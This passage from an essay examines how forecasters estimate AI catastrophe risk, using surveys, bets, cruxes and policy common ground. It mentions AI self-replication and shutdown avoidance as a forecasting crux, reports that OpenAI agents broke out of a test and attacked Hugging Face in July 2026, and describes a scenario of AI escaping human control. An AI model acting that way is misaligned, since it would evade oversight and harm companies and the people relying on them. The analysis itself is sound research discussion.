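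Critics object that multiplying the probabilities of many steps biases the result downwards, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so an argument looks weaker the more steps it has. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% will give a ten-step argument at most a 35% chance, even if every step is practically certain.

Forecasters also find it hard to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Ben may think AI systems are unlikely to seek power at all. When he estimates the chance that people would fail to stop them, he should imagine a world in which he has already been wrong about how AI behaves. If he imagines today's world instead, his estimate will probably be too low.

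One way to detect this bias is to break down the opposite outcome. Suppose humanity survives only if five safeguards all work, and a forecaster gives each a 90% chance of working if the earlier ones worked. The chance of survival is then 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of catastrophe. If the same forecaster got 5% by listing the things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, they have to revise at least one of the two lists.

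Reluctance to state very small probabilities can create the opposite bias. A forecaster who dislikes writing anything below 0.1% will never give a lower overall estimate, even though multiplying several moderate probabilities can easily produce one. The skeptic who hedged upwards may have done this.

A group's median forecasts can be inconsistent with each other even when each member's own forecasts are consistent. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants about six bad outcomes from AI by 2100, ranging from extinction to widespread misery. The concerned group's median estimates for the six add up to 23.5%, but its median for the chance that one of them would happen was 35%. This gap doesn't show that any participant was incoherent.

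### Equivalent questions should get equivalent answers

A coherent person gives the same answer to two questions that ask the same thing in different words. AI researchers as a group did not do this in the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

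An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 69 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no one person gave contradictory answers. But the organizers assigned the questions at random, so chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

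The questions did differ in other ways. Before answering about all occupations, researchers considered when machines would take over several particular jobs. This may have reminded them of work that seems hard to automate, whereas the automation of "every task" is abstract and easy to accept.

Because of this discrepancy, a researcher could reach quite different estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 depending on which question she had just answered. If machines are likely to outperform people at everything by 2047, they would have more than fifty years to cause a catastrophe before 2100. If the date is 2116, there is a good chance that such machines won't exist this century.

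The answer format can have an even larger effect. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public, people who answered in percentages put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at a few percent. Others saw the odds of some very rare events before answering in the form "1 in X". Their median was about one in 30 million, roughly a million times lower.

Neither format is clearly right. Asking for a percentage encourages people to answer in whole numbers such as 1 or 5, which may be far too high for a rare event. But giving examples of extremely rare events suggests that extinction is one too, which people concerned about AI risk dispute. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the institute's researchers, says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He adds that the true probabilities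 could be higher or lower than the ones people report.

Experienced forecasters are probably less vulnerable to these effects than the public, but they also make mistakes with small numbers. One participant in the collaboration found that a typo had made a forecast ten times too low. Another misread the question twice. They raised their estimate after noticing that an economic collapse would also count as a catastrophe, then lowered it after working out that a collapse large enough to count would mean the death of about 85% of humanity.

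### How much the corrections changed

Removing inconsistencies did not favour one side in the collaboration. The skeptic who expected only upward changes raised an estimate, while the two skeptics who compared their estimates with other calculations lowered theirs. No concerned participant mentioned an inconsistency as a reason for changing a forecast.

The corrections also did almost nothing to narrow the gap between the groups. The largest of the three was half a percentage point, while the groups' medians were about 25 points apart. One forecaster raised their estimate a hundredfold, from one in a hundred million to one in a million, but the concerned group would still consider that far too low.

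### Whether a confident dismissal is reasonable

Some skeptics dismiss the risk without giving any number, so there is nothing to check for coherence. The philosopher Richard Chappell, in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, tries to show how much confidence such a dismissal requires. His argument has four premises:

1. People will develop superintelligence sooner or later, and there is at least a 1% chance that they will do so within five years.
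2. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive this for long.
3. Even if AI improves slowly, people could gradually lose control over their future.
4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or loss of control, and even a 1% chance of developing such a technology within a decade makes the risk credible.

He concludes that AI risk urgently deserves research and precautions, and he asks anyone who disagrees which premise they reject.

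The argument allows for quite low estimates. If there is a 1% chance of superintelligence within a decade and a 10% chance that it would then destroy humanity, the risk is 0.1%, which is what many skeptics already believe. A skeptic who accepts the first number can get below 0.01% only by putting the second below 1%, which means being more than 99% sure that humanity would survive a technology nobody has yet seen.

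One critic who took up Chappell's challenge in the comments rejected two of the premises. He put the chance of superintelligence arriving in any given decade at far below 1%, and argued that current language models are not progress towards it because they can't identify and efficiently learn the skills they lack. He also argued that the risk doesn't deserve more attention, because companies and governments already take it seriously and nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist.

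Chappell answered that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade that follows surprising progress and in which a fair number of experts think it may be close. He also stressed that giving something a 1% chance is very different from saying it will happen.

Another commenter supported the first premise by dividing the probability for a century among its decades. If superintelligence has a 25% chance of arriving within a century, spreading that chance evenly gives each decade 2.5%. Cutting the next decade's share to a fifth of that still leaves 0.5%. A skeptic who accepts the 25% can consistently give the next decade less than 0.5%, but only by moving more of the probability to later decades, and he should be able to explain why.

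A third participant objected that a 2% forecast of superintelligence within a decade is unfalsifiable, because if the decade passes without it, people who said 0.002%, 2% or even 60% can all claim to have been right. This is true of any single forecast short of certainty, including the skeptic's 0.002%. But a decade without superintelligence would still favour the 0.002% forecast over the 60% one by a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, since the first gave that outcome a probability of almost 100% and the second gave it only 40%. The ratio between 0.002% and 2% would be only 1.02, so the same outcome would be almost no evidence about which of those two forecasts was better.

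Chappell's first premise is a claim about what reasonable people should believe, which the rules of probability don't establish. Someone who gives superintelligence a one-in-a-million chance of arriving this decade may still have consistent probabilities. The argument is most useful for finding out what a dismissive skeptic disputes. Chappell's critic disagreed about both how likely the technology is and whether more safety research would help, and changing the probability estimate would not have settled the disagreement about research.

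### Coherence and accuracy

There is some evidence that coherent forecasters are also more accurate, which would make checking for coherence more useful. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski, Olson, Mandel and Twardy asked people groups of related questions and measured how far their answers departed from the rules of probability. They corrected each person's answers to make them coherent, then gave more weight to people whose answers had needed less correction. The resulting averages were up to 30% more accurate than simple averages.

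This supports paying less attention to forecasters who contradict themselves. But the researchers could measure accuracy only because their questions had known answers, and, as with any forecasting record, skill on such questions may not carry over to AI. The method would also make little difference in the AI dispute, because the participants in the collaboration rarely contradicted themselves.

Two people can pass every consistency check and still disagree widely. Suppose Anna now puts the risk at 50% and Ben still puts it at 0.1%, only because they disagree about how advanced AI systems would behave. Each person's overall estimate can be consistent with the probabilities they give to its parts, and each can expect future increases and decreases in their estimate to cancel out on average.

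Suppose Anna puts the probability of catastrophe at 50%, Ben puts it at 0.1%, and neither will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. An outsider could still buy a ticket from Ben for 10 cents that pays $100 if a catastrophe occurs, then sell it to Anna for $50, making a certain profit of $49.90. Anna and Ben together are sure to lose that amount, but neither has a reason to change their estimate, because each thinks the price they traded at was fair.

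## Forecasts and bets that have come due

Neither months of debate nor correcting inconsistent estimates brought the two sides much closer, but events may have more effect. Rosenberg and colleagues report that six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the 2023 collaboration. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

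Some forecasts from those years have now come due, so we can check who was right and whether that changed anyone's mind.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By 2025, the organizers of the 2022 tournament knew the answers to 38 of its 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Each group had given these probabilities to what AI systems went on to achieve:

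| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best school mathematicians. The superforecasters' median forecast was that an AI would win gold in 2035, and the experts' was 2030.

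On all four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did. The combined likelihood ratio would be about 65 in the experts' favour if the questions were independent, but all four outcomes resulted from the rapid improvement of language models. Counting them as a single surprise would reduce the ratio to between two and four.

The experts' greater accuracy on AI may also have had little to do with understanding it. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in green technology too, and were less accurate there. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.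 Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and progress in AI was in fact fast.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The organizers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust. This result is only weak evidence that foresight about AI is unrelated to views on AI risk, because the accuracy score also covers hydrogen prices, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. Someone who foresaw the rise of language models could still have a mediocre score. More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom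 will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

An earlier contest makes the superforecasters' record on AI look worse. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had corrected much of their error, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

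People don't always underestimate AI, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others. The median forecast fell far short only on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where it was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and some had expected companies to be reluctant to report high scores.

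### Similar dates, different risks

Experts and superforecasters now largely agree on when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined AGI as a system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

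In summer 2025, a panel of experts and superforecasters rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Nine months later, 264 of them answered again. The experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. Both groups raised their ratings, the superforecasters by more, and this is better evidence of learning than if the groups had moved toward each other.

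Even these revised forecasts may be too low. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In the same survey, the experts' median forecast for the best result by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

Agreement about dates matters less than it seems, because the concerned and the skeptics already agreed in 2023 that very capable AI was coming. The skeptics gave a median 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

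The newest risk estimates come from May and June 2026. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panel members estimated the chance of a catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. They did so for two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians:

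| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Learning which of these worlds we live in would therefore change the typical expert's estimate for 2100 by a factor of five. The two groups in the 2023 collaboration ended with medians of 20% and 0.12%, which differ by a factor of about 170. The two sets of estimates are for different outcomes, since a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity need not be existential, but the comparison suggests that even decisive news about the speed of AI progress would leave most of the dispute unresolved.

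### Where the 2023 cruxes stand

The participants in the 2023 collaboration chose events, called cruxes, that might change their minds. Almost all have a deadline of 2030, so most are still unresolved. The table gives four, with the concerned group's median first and the skeptics' second. "Risk" is the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
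|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 23% / 0.1% |
| AI causes two disasters with large and increasing death tolls | 9% / 0.2% | 37% / 0.32% | 23% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters as a group change their views on AI risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 17% / 0.02% |
| Highly respected alignment researchers change theirs | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32% / 0.1% |

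The replication and shutdown question was one of the few that mattered to both groups, and it remains open as of October 2026. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is relevant but does not meet the question's description on its own. An evaluator would have to find that an agent could keep copies of itself running, pay for them and stop people from switching them off. Breaking out of a test and attacking another company does not show that an agent has all three abilities.

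If an evaluator did find them, the skeptics' median would rise tenfold, but only to 1%. The groups would still be 24 percentage points apart, but the ratio of the concerned group's odds to the skeptics' would fall from about 300 to about 33, which would be substantial progress.

By June 2026, no single AI-driven event had killed 50 people or done $100 billion of damage, and forecasters surveyed that month still treated one as a future event. The median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance by 2050, higher than the median expert's 62%. Many people who doubt that AI will end humanity evidently expect it to do serious harm.

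Such disasters could raise or lower the concerned group's estimates. The 2023 list contained two versions of this question. In one, the group's median risk would rise from 23% to 37% if the disasters happened, and in the other it would fall from 23% to 17%. Deaths caused by AI would show that the danger is real, but they might also frighten governments into acting before something worse happened. Unless both sides agree beforehand which effect they expect to be larger, each could claim the same disaster as support.

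The third question on the list mattered most to the skeptics. Superforecasters have changed their views of how important AI will be, but that is not the same as changing their views of the risk. The published catastrophe figures for 2026 are medians for experts only.

The fourth question mattered a great deal to the concerned group, who would lower their estimate to 6% if researchers they respect became less worried. There is little sign so far that those researchers have. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The concerned group also started the collaboration at 25%, but they were different people answering a slightly different question.

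The list also helps explain why the Olympiad result persuaded so few people. One of the questions was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems. If it did, the skeptics' median probability of catastrophe would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the concerned group's would be 20% instead of 24%, so both sides had effectively said in advance that success in mathematics would barely change their estimates.

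### Who has changed their mind

The clearest changes in named people's forecasts are about when AGI will arrive, not the level of risk. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows individual forecasters, because a group's average can change just because different people answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, all researchers at the AI Futures Project, moved their dates for AGI later over the course of 2025, but Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier in 2026. By the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), their dates had moved slightly earlier still, and the team felt somewhat more confident in them.

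These forecasters clearly revise their forecasts in both directions in response to evidence. But all three are on the concerned side, and a person can expect AGI two years sooner without changing how much they fear it. There is no comparable record of a prominent skeptic raising a stated estimate of extinction risk because of the incidents of 2026, or of a prominent concerned researcher lowering one because AI had behaved well.

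Most of the forecasters who rated AI's future impact twice also changed their answers little. After the same nine months of news, about three-quarters of the panel stayed within one point of their first rating, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

### Betting without shared premises

Two people can bet on AI without sharing a prior or a theory of how AI works, as long as they agree on how to decide who won.

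Suppose Anna and Ben hold the two groups' median views on the replication and shutdown question. Anna thinks there is a 25% chance that the answer will be yes by 2030, and Ben thinks there is a 1% chance. Ben sells Anna a ticket for $13 that pays $100 if the answer is yes. Anna thinks the ticket is worth $25 and Ben thinks it is worth $1, so each expects to gain $12. Any price between $1 and $25 would attract them both. If they had a common prior, Ben would have taken Anna's eagerness to buy as a warning that she knew something he didn't, but people who accept that their priors differ have no such reason to hold back.

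A bet discourages exaggeration, because someone who claims 60% while believing 10% must either refuse offers that look good at 60% or accept them and expect to lose money. It also forces people to replace claims like "AI will become dangerous" with ones a third person could check.

The wording of a question can still spoil the result. In its June survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, so anyone who had bet on a restriction would have won nothing from an event very close to what they predicted.

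A bet can also pay out on a technicality. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a person who thinks AI is dangerous may read "an AI resists being shut down" and picture a system defying a government, while a skeptic pictures harmless behaviour that barely meets the definition. If the harmless version occurs, the skeptic will pay and feel no need to reconsider.

### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the Olympiad

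The best-known forecasting contest within the field was between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, both of whom worry about AI. Yudkowsky expects AI to become dangerous abruptly, while Christiano expects a more gradual, though still fast, transformation. They debated this at length in 2021 and found it hard to name a near-term event that they would forecast differently.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually settled on forecasting the Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano put the chance that AI would be capable of a gold medal by the 2025 contest at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. AI systems performed at that level in July 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was more accurate.

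Yudkowsky's victory was small. If we take Christiano's forecast as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%, AI's success has a likelihood ratio of two in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had considered the two men equally reliable on such questions should now think Yudkowsky twice as likely as Christiano to be the better guide. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been only about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, because both had expected failure.

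It is even less clear that the result supports Yudkowsky's theory. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medal revealed little new ability. Google had already announced in May 2025 that one of its models had solved a medium-hard problem from that year's US olympiad, and older models had come close. The systems that won gold did not solve the contest's hardest problem. On this account, AI reached gold by steady improvement, much as Christiano had described, but faster than he had forecast. He could raise his estimate of the speed of progress and still believe it will be gradual.

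### Betting on the end of the world

Nobody can bet on extinction in the ordinary way. A ticket that pays $100 if humanity dies out is worthless even to someone certain that it will, because nobody would be left to pay or collect.

The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky got round this in 2017 by having Caplan, the skeptic, pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. This arrangement lets Yudkowsky use the money before any catastrophe.

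Yudkowsky could have accepted these terms even if he put the chance of doom by 2030 well below 50%. He would break even at 50% if interest were ignored, but repaying double after 13 years amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If he could earn 5% above inflation on the $100, it would grow to about $189 by 2030, and he would break even at a doom probability of about 6%. If he could earn 2%, he would break even at about 35%. Someone who ordinarily borrows at more than 5.5% above inflation could accept the bet without expecting any catastrophe.

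Caplan has to allow for the chance that Yudkowsky will be unable to pay in 2030, which makes the price an even poorer guide to what either man believes. Larger stakes would make this problem worse, since few people can guarantee a large debt for 13 years. A concerned person with savings also has little need for such a loan, because she can spend her own money before any catastrophe.

The bet will settle who owes whom in 2030, but humanity's survival until then would be strong evidence only against the view that doom by that date was nearly certain.

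### Why a failed forecast rarely settles the dispute

Every forecast depends on both a theory and auxiliary assumptions, such as how good today's systems are, how much money companies will invest, or whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. When a forecast fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions was wrong, but the failure does not show which. The philosophers of science Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine made this point about experiments in physics. It applies even more strongly to AI, where the auxiliary assumptions are much less secure.

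Suppose Anna is 80% confident in a theory about AI and 50% confident in an unrelated auxiliary assumption, and her forecast will come true if and only if both are right. If the forecast fails, the rules of probability say her confidence should fall to 67% in the theory and 17% in the assumption. The assumption loses more because she was less confident in it. Ben agrees with her about the assumption but gave the theory only a 20% chance, which should fall to 11%. Both have then halved their odds on the theory, so measured in odds they are as far apart as before.

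In February 2026, the *AI 2027* team graded its forecasts for the scenario's first year. It concluded that events had moved about 65% as fast as the scenario depicted. One of the lowest scores, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up the development of AI software, which is the quantity the scenario depends on most. In the scenario, this acceleration turns capable systems into superintelligent ones.

Kokotajlo and Lifland blame an auxiliary assumption for the low score. They now think they overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. By their revised estimate, the speedup has been smaller than they forecast throughout but has grown at roughly the rate they expected. This may well be right, and Lifland grants that it is still a relevant change of mind. But nobody can observe the speedup directly, so the old starting value, the new one and the current level are all educated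 guesses. A skeptic could conclude that the theory was wrong and that its defenders adjusted the starting value to save it.

The team's successes are just as open to interpretation. The scenario also forecast the leading AI company's revenue, and actual revenue overtook the forecast after the grading. The team considers this important because customers pay for what AI can really do. But a skeptic who sees AI as a technology like electricity would also expect companies to earn a great deal from it. For the same reason, critics give little weight to the overall score of 65%, which mostly reflects benchmark results and data centre construction.

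The scenario's most distinctive prediction has not yet come due. It describes fairly ordinary progress until early 2027, when AI begins to improve itself so quickly that it escapes human control. A good score for 2025 is therefore only weak evidence for the later part. Lifland still expects plenty of evidence about that part to arrive before then, but he thinks it will take care to interpret and worries that people won't update because no single piece will be conclusive.

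Forecasters can learn more from a failed forecast if they test their auxiliary assumptions before it comes due. If Anna had been 95% sure of her assumptions instead of 50%, the same failure would have cut her confidence in the theory from 80% to 17%. For *AI 2027*, this would have meant measuring how much AI sped up programmers and researchers in 2025, by a method that skeptics also accepted, before forecasting how fast that speedup would grow.

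## Agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why

Governments have to decide how to treat AI long before most forecasts about it can be checked. That would be easier if people worried about catastrophic risk and skeptics could support the same measures for different reasons.

### How people agree without shared principles

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people in legal disputes often agree on a result and a fairly narrow reason for it, and leave the deeper principle open. When they disagree about something abstract, they turn to something more specific. Two judges, for example, may agree that a factory must pay for poisoning a river, although one cares about the neighbours' rights and the other wants to discourage pollution. Sunstein sees such agreements as a source of social stability and a way for people with different beliefs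 to show each other respect.

The people who drafted the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights agreed on a list of rights but disagreed about where rights come from.

This approach suits disputes that people can't expect to settle soon, about a problem they must deal with now. A skeptic may deny that AI is such a problem, so even the decision to set reasons aside depends on a premise. Two people who stop arguing once they agree on a policy may also never discover a better one that both would have preferred.

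### When a 1% and a 25% estimate lead to the same policy

Rosenberg and colleagues report that one skeptic in the 2023 collaboration thought even a large gap between estimates need not matter for policy. This person saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were "too damn high".

Whether this is right depends on what the response costs and how much it helps. Sixty percent of humanity is about 5 billion people. Suppose that preventing one death is worth $1 million, so that preventing the whole disaster is worth $5,000 trillion. A measure is then worth its cost if:

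chance of the disaster × share of the risk the measure removes × $5,000 trillion > cost of the measure

Consider two measures with invented figures. Auditing AI companies costs $20 billion and removes 1% of the risk. A long slowdown in AI development costs $50 trillion in lost growth and removes half of the risk. Their value depends on a person's estimate:

| Estimate of the risk | Value of audits (cost: $20 billion) | Value of slowdown (cost: $50 trillion) |
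|---|---|---|
| 25% | $12.5 trillion | $625 trillion |
| 1% | $500 billion | $25 trillion |
| 0.12% | $60 billion | $3 trillion |
| 0.01% | $5 billion | $250 billion |

The audits are worth their cost to anyone who puts the risk above 0.04%, and the slowdown to anyone who puts it above 2%. People at 1% and 25% should therefore both support the audits, so the skeptic is right about the audits but wrong about the slowdown. The audits would still be worthwhile at 0.12%, the skeptic group's final median for an existential catastrophe, but not at 0.01%.

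The calculation assumes that everyone agrees on what a measure would do. Someone who shares LeCun's fear of centralized control may expect a slowdown to put AI in fewer hands, and would count that as a further drawback. But audits may also uncover fraud or security flaws, so a person who thinks extinction is practically impossible can still have good reason to want them.

### What the authors of *AI 2027* share with their critics

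In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which sets out what Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agree on with Narayanan and Kapoor. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the five together and wrote the first draft, which they rewrote until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini looked for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. They still disagreed greatly about the long term, so the workshop showed them roughly where their dispute begins.

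Both sides expect AI to remain a fairly normal technology until the arrival of what they call strong AGI, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and cheaper. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. All five thought it would probably not arrive before 2029, although the *AI 2027* side only barely thought so, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Both sides thought that AI might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

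Two sides that agree on a forecast can both be wrong. The five expected that, before strong AGI, AI would work mostly as a tool and be unable to operate on its own for long periods. In July 2026, OpenAI's models targeted Hugging Face and another company over four days, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter*. Four days may not count as a long period, but the models did not behave much like tools.

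The five agree that nobody has solved alignment and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often without evaluations detecting it. They want independent auditors to examine the most advanced systems during and after training. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and outside safety researchers, and government staff with the expertise to follow what the industry is doing. None of them would let current AI systems control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They all think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use AI against cyberattacks.

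The two sides have different reasons for supporting some of these measures:

| Measure | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Research on alignment | Extremely important, because they expect other safeguards to fail against superhuman AI | Helpful, but other safeguards will also help to manage AI |
| Safeguards that work even if alignment fails | Helpful for weaker systems | Helpful for managing AI in general |
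| Openness about AI that does AI research | Such research could cause an explosion in AI's abilities | Openness helps with oversight even if no explosion occurs |

This comes close to what Sunstein describes, because the five name specific measures and leave the larger dispute open. However, they agree on more than the measures, and a more thorough skeptic might have agreed to much less. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems are often misaligned in ways that evaluations miss, which many skeptics would not. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they object to being called AI skeptics and remark that only people in Silicon Valley could see their view that way.

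### RAND's search for a common goal

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, have tried to find agreement on a much broader goal. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity will benefit from AI only if people can live alongside it while keeping a meaningful say over their lives, and if rival powers keep the world stable enough to make that possible.

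*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Yuan, 2026) introduces the RAND report to Chinese readers. Yuan thinks the debate between people who insist on rapid progress and people who see AI as an existential threat often obscures the question of how humanity can keep its options open. The report offers even the United States and China a reason to cooperate, since neither wants to lose the ability to determine its own course.

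This reverses Sunstein's method, in which people who disagree about abstractions look for agreement on particulars. Almost everyone can support "meaningful agency", but LeCun could cite it to oppose limits on open AI models, and Yampolskiy could cite it to oppose building superintelligence. The shared goal may help rival governments start talking, but it doesn't settle what they should do.

RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* also assumes a real possibility that AI will soon match or exceed people in nearly every field of economic or military importance. Skeptics who find this far-fetched have little reason to redesign global security around it.

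A more modest approach is to look for "no-regrets" actions, which a government would be glad to have taken however AI develops. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) describes a meeting where two members of Congress and a group of experts discussed such actions against misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and loss of control.

### What AI company employees agreed on

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not yet ask for a slowdown. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that both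 companies welcomed the idea.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi, who fears that AI could kill everyone, considers the letter's wording masterful, though he would have said more about the danger. Its authors avoided the words "pause" and "slowdown" and did not spell out the existential threats, so people who only wanted governments to be ready could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk.

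The signatories disagreed about some things. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several who had reservations. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a planned response to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like companies to start designing them voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

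These are mostly disagreements about the remedy. Everyone who signed accepted that there is a real risk of AI improving faster than people can understand or control it. Skeptics dispute this premise, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it too. The signatories agreed on the reason for acting and left open what to do, which is nearly the opposite of what Sunstein describes. Nobody had to give a probability, so their estimates of the risk may still differ widely.

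Laura Weidinger of Google gave a reason that a skeptic could accept more easily. If AI will be as transformational as electricity, she wrote, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity.

Schulman hopes the statement will help create common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. This could matter even if the statement changes nobody's estimate of the risk. Each company may be willing to slow down if its rivals do, but keep racing because it doesn't know they are willing too. Every company can learn from a public list of names that people at the others see the problem, and that the others know this as well. The list still doesn't bind anyone to slow down.

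### Why a skeptic might pay for brakes

A skeptic who rejects the signatories' premise could still support their request, because governments can develop the tools for a slowdown without using them. In the example above, a slowdown was worthwhile only to people who put the risk above 2%. Suppose Ben puts the risk at 0.12% but sees a 2% chance that new evidence will raise his estimate to 4%. To be consistent, he must expect his estimate to fall to about 0.04% if that evidence doesn't appear.

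At 4%, the slowdown would be worth $100 trillion and cost $50 trillion, a net gain of $50 trillion. A 2% chance of that gain is worth $1 trillion. If a slowdown would be impossible without preparation, Ben should be willing to spend up to $1 trillion preparing for one that he thinks will almost certainly be unnecessary.

But Ben must also consider whether governments would use the tools when they shouldn't. If his estimate falls to 0.04%, a slowdown would cost about $49 trillion more than it was worth. A roughly 2% chance that governments would impose one anyway would cancel his entire expected gain. Skeptics who distrust governments can therefore reasonably oppose even the preparations, and telling them that nobody is asking for a slowdown now will not satisfy them.

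### What the economists agreed on

The economists' statement from the same month leaves extinction aside. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed it. The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They call for more research on its economic effects and for policies and institutions that help AI complement people's abilities.

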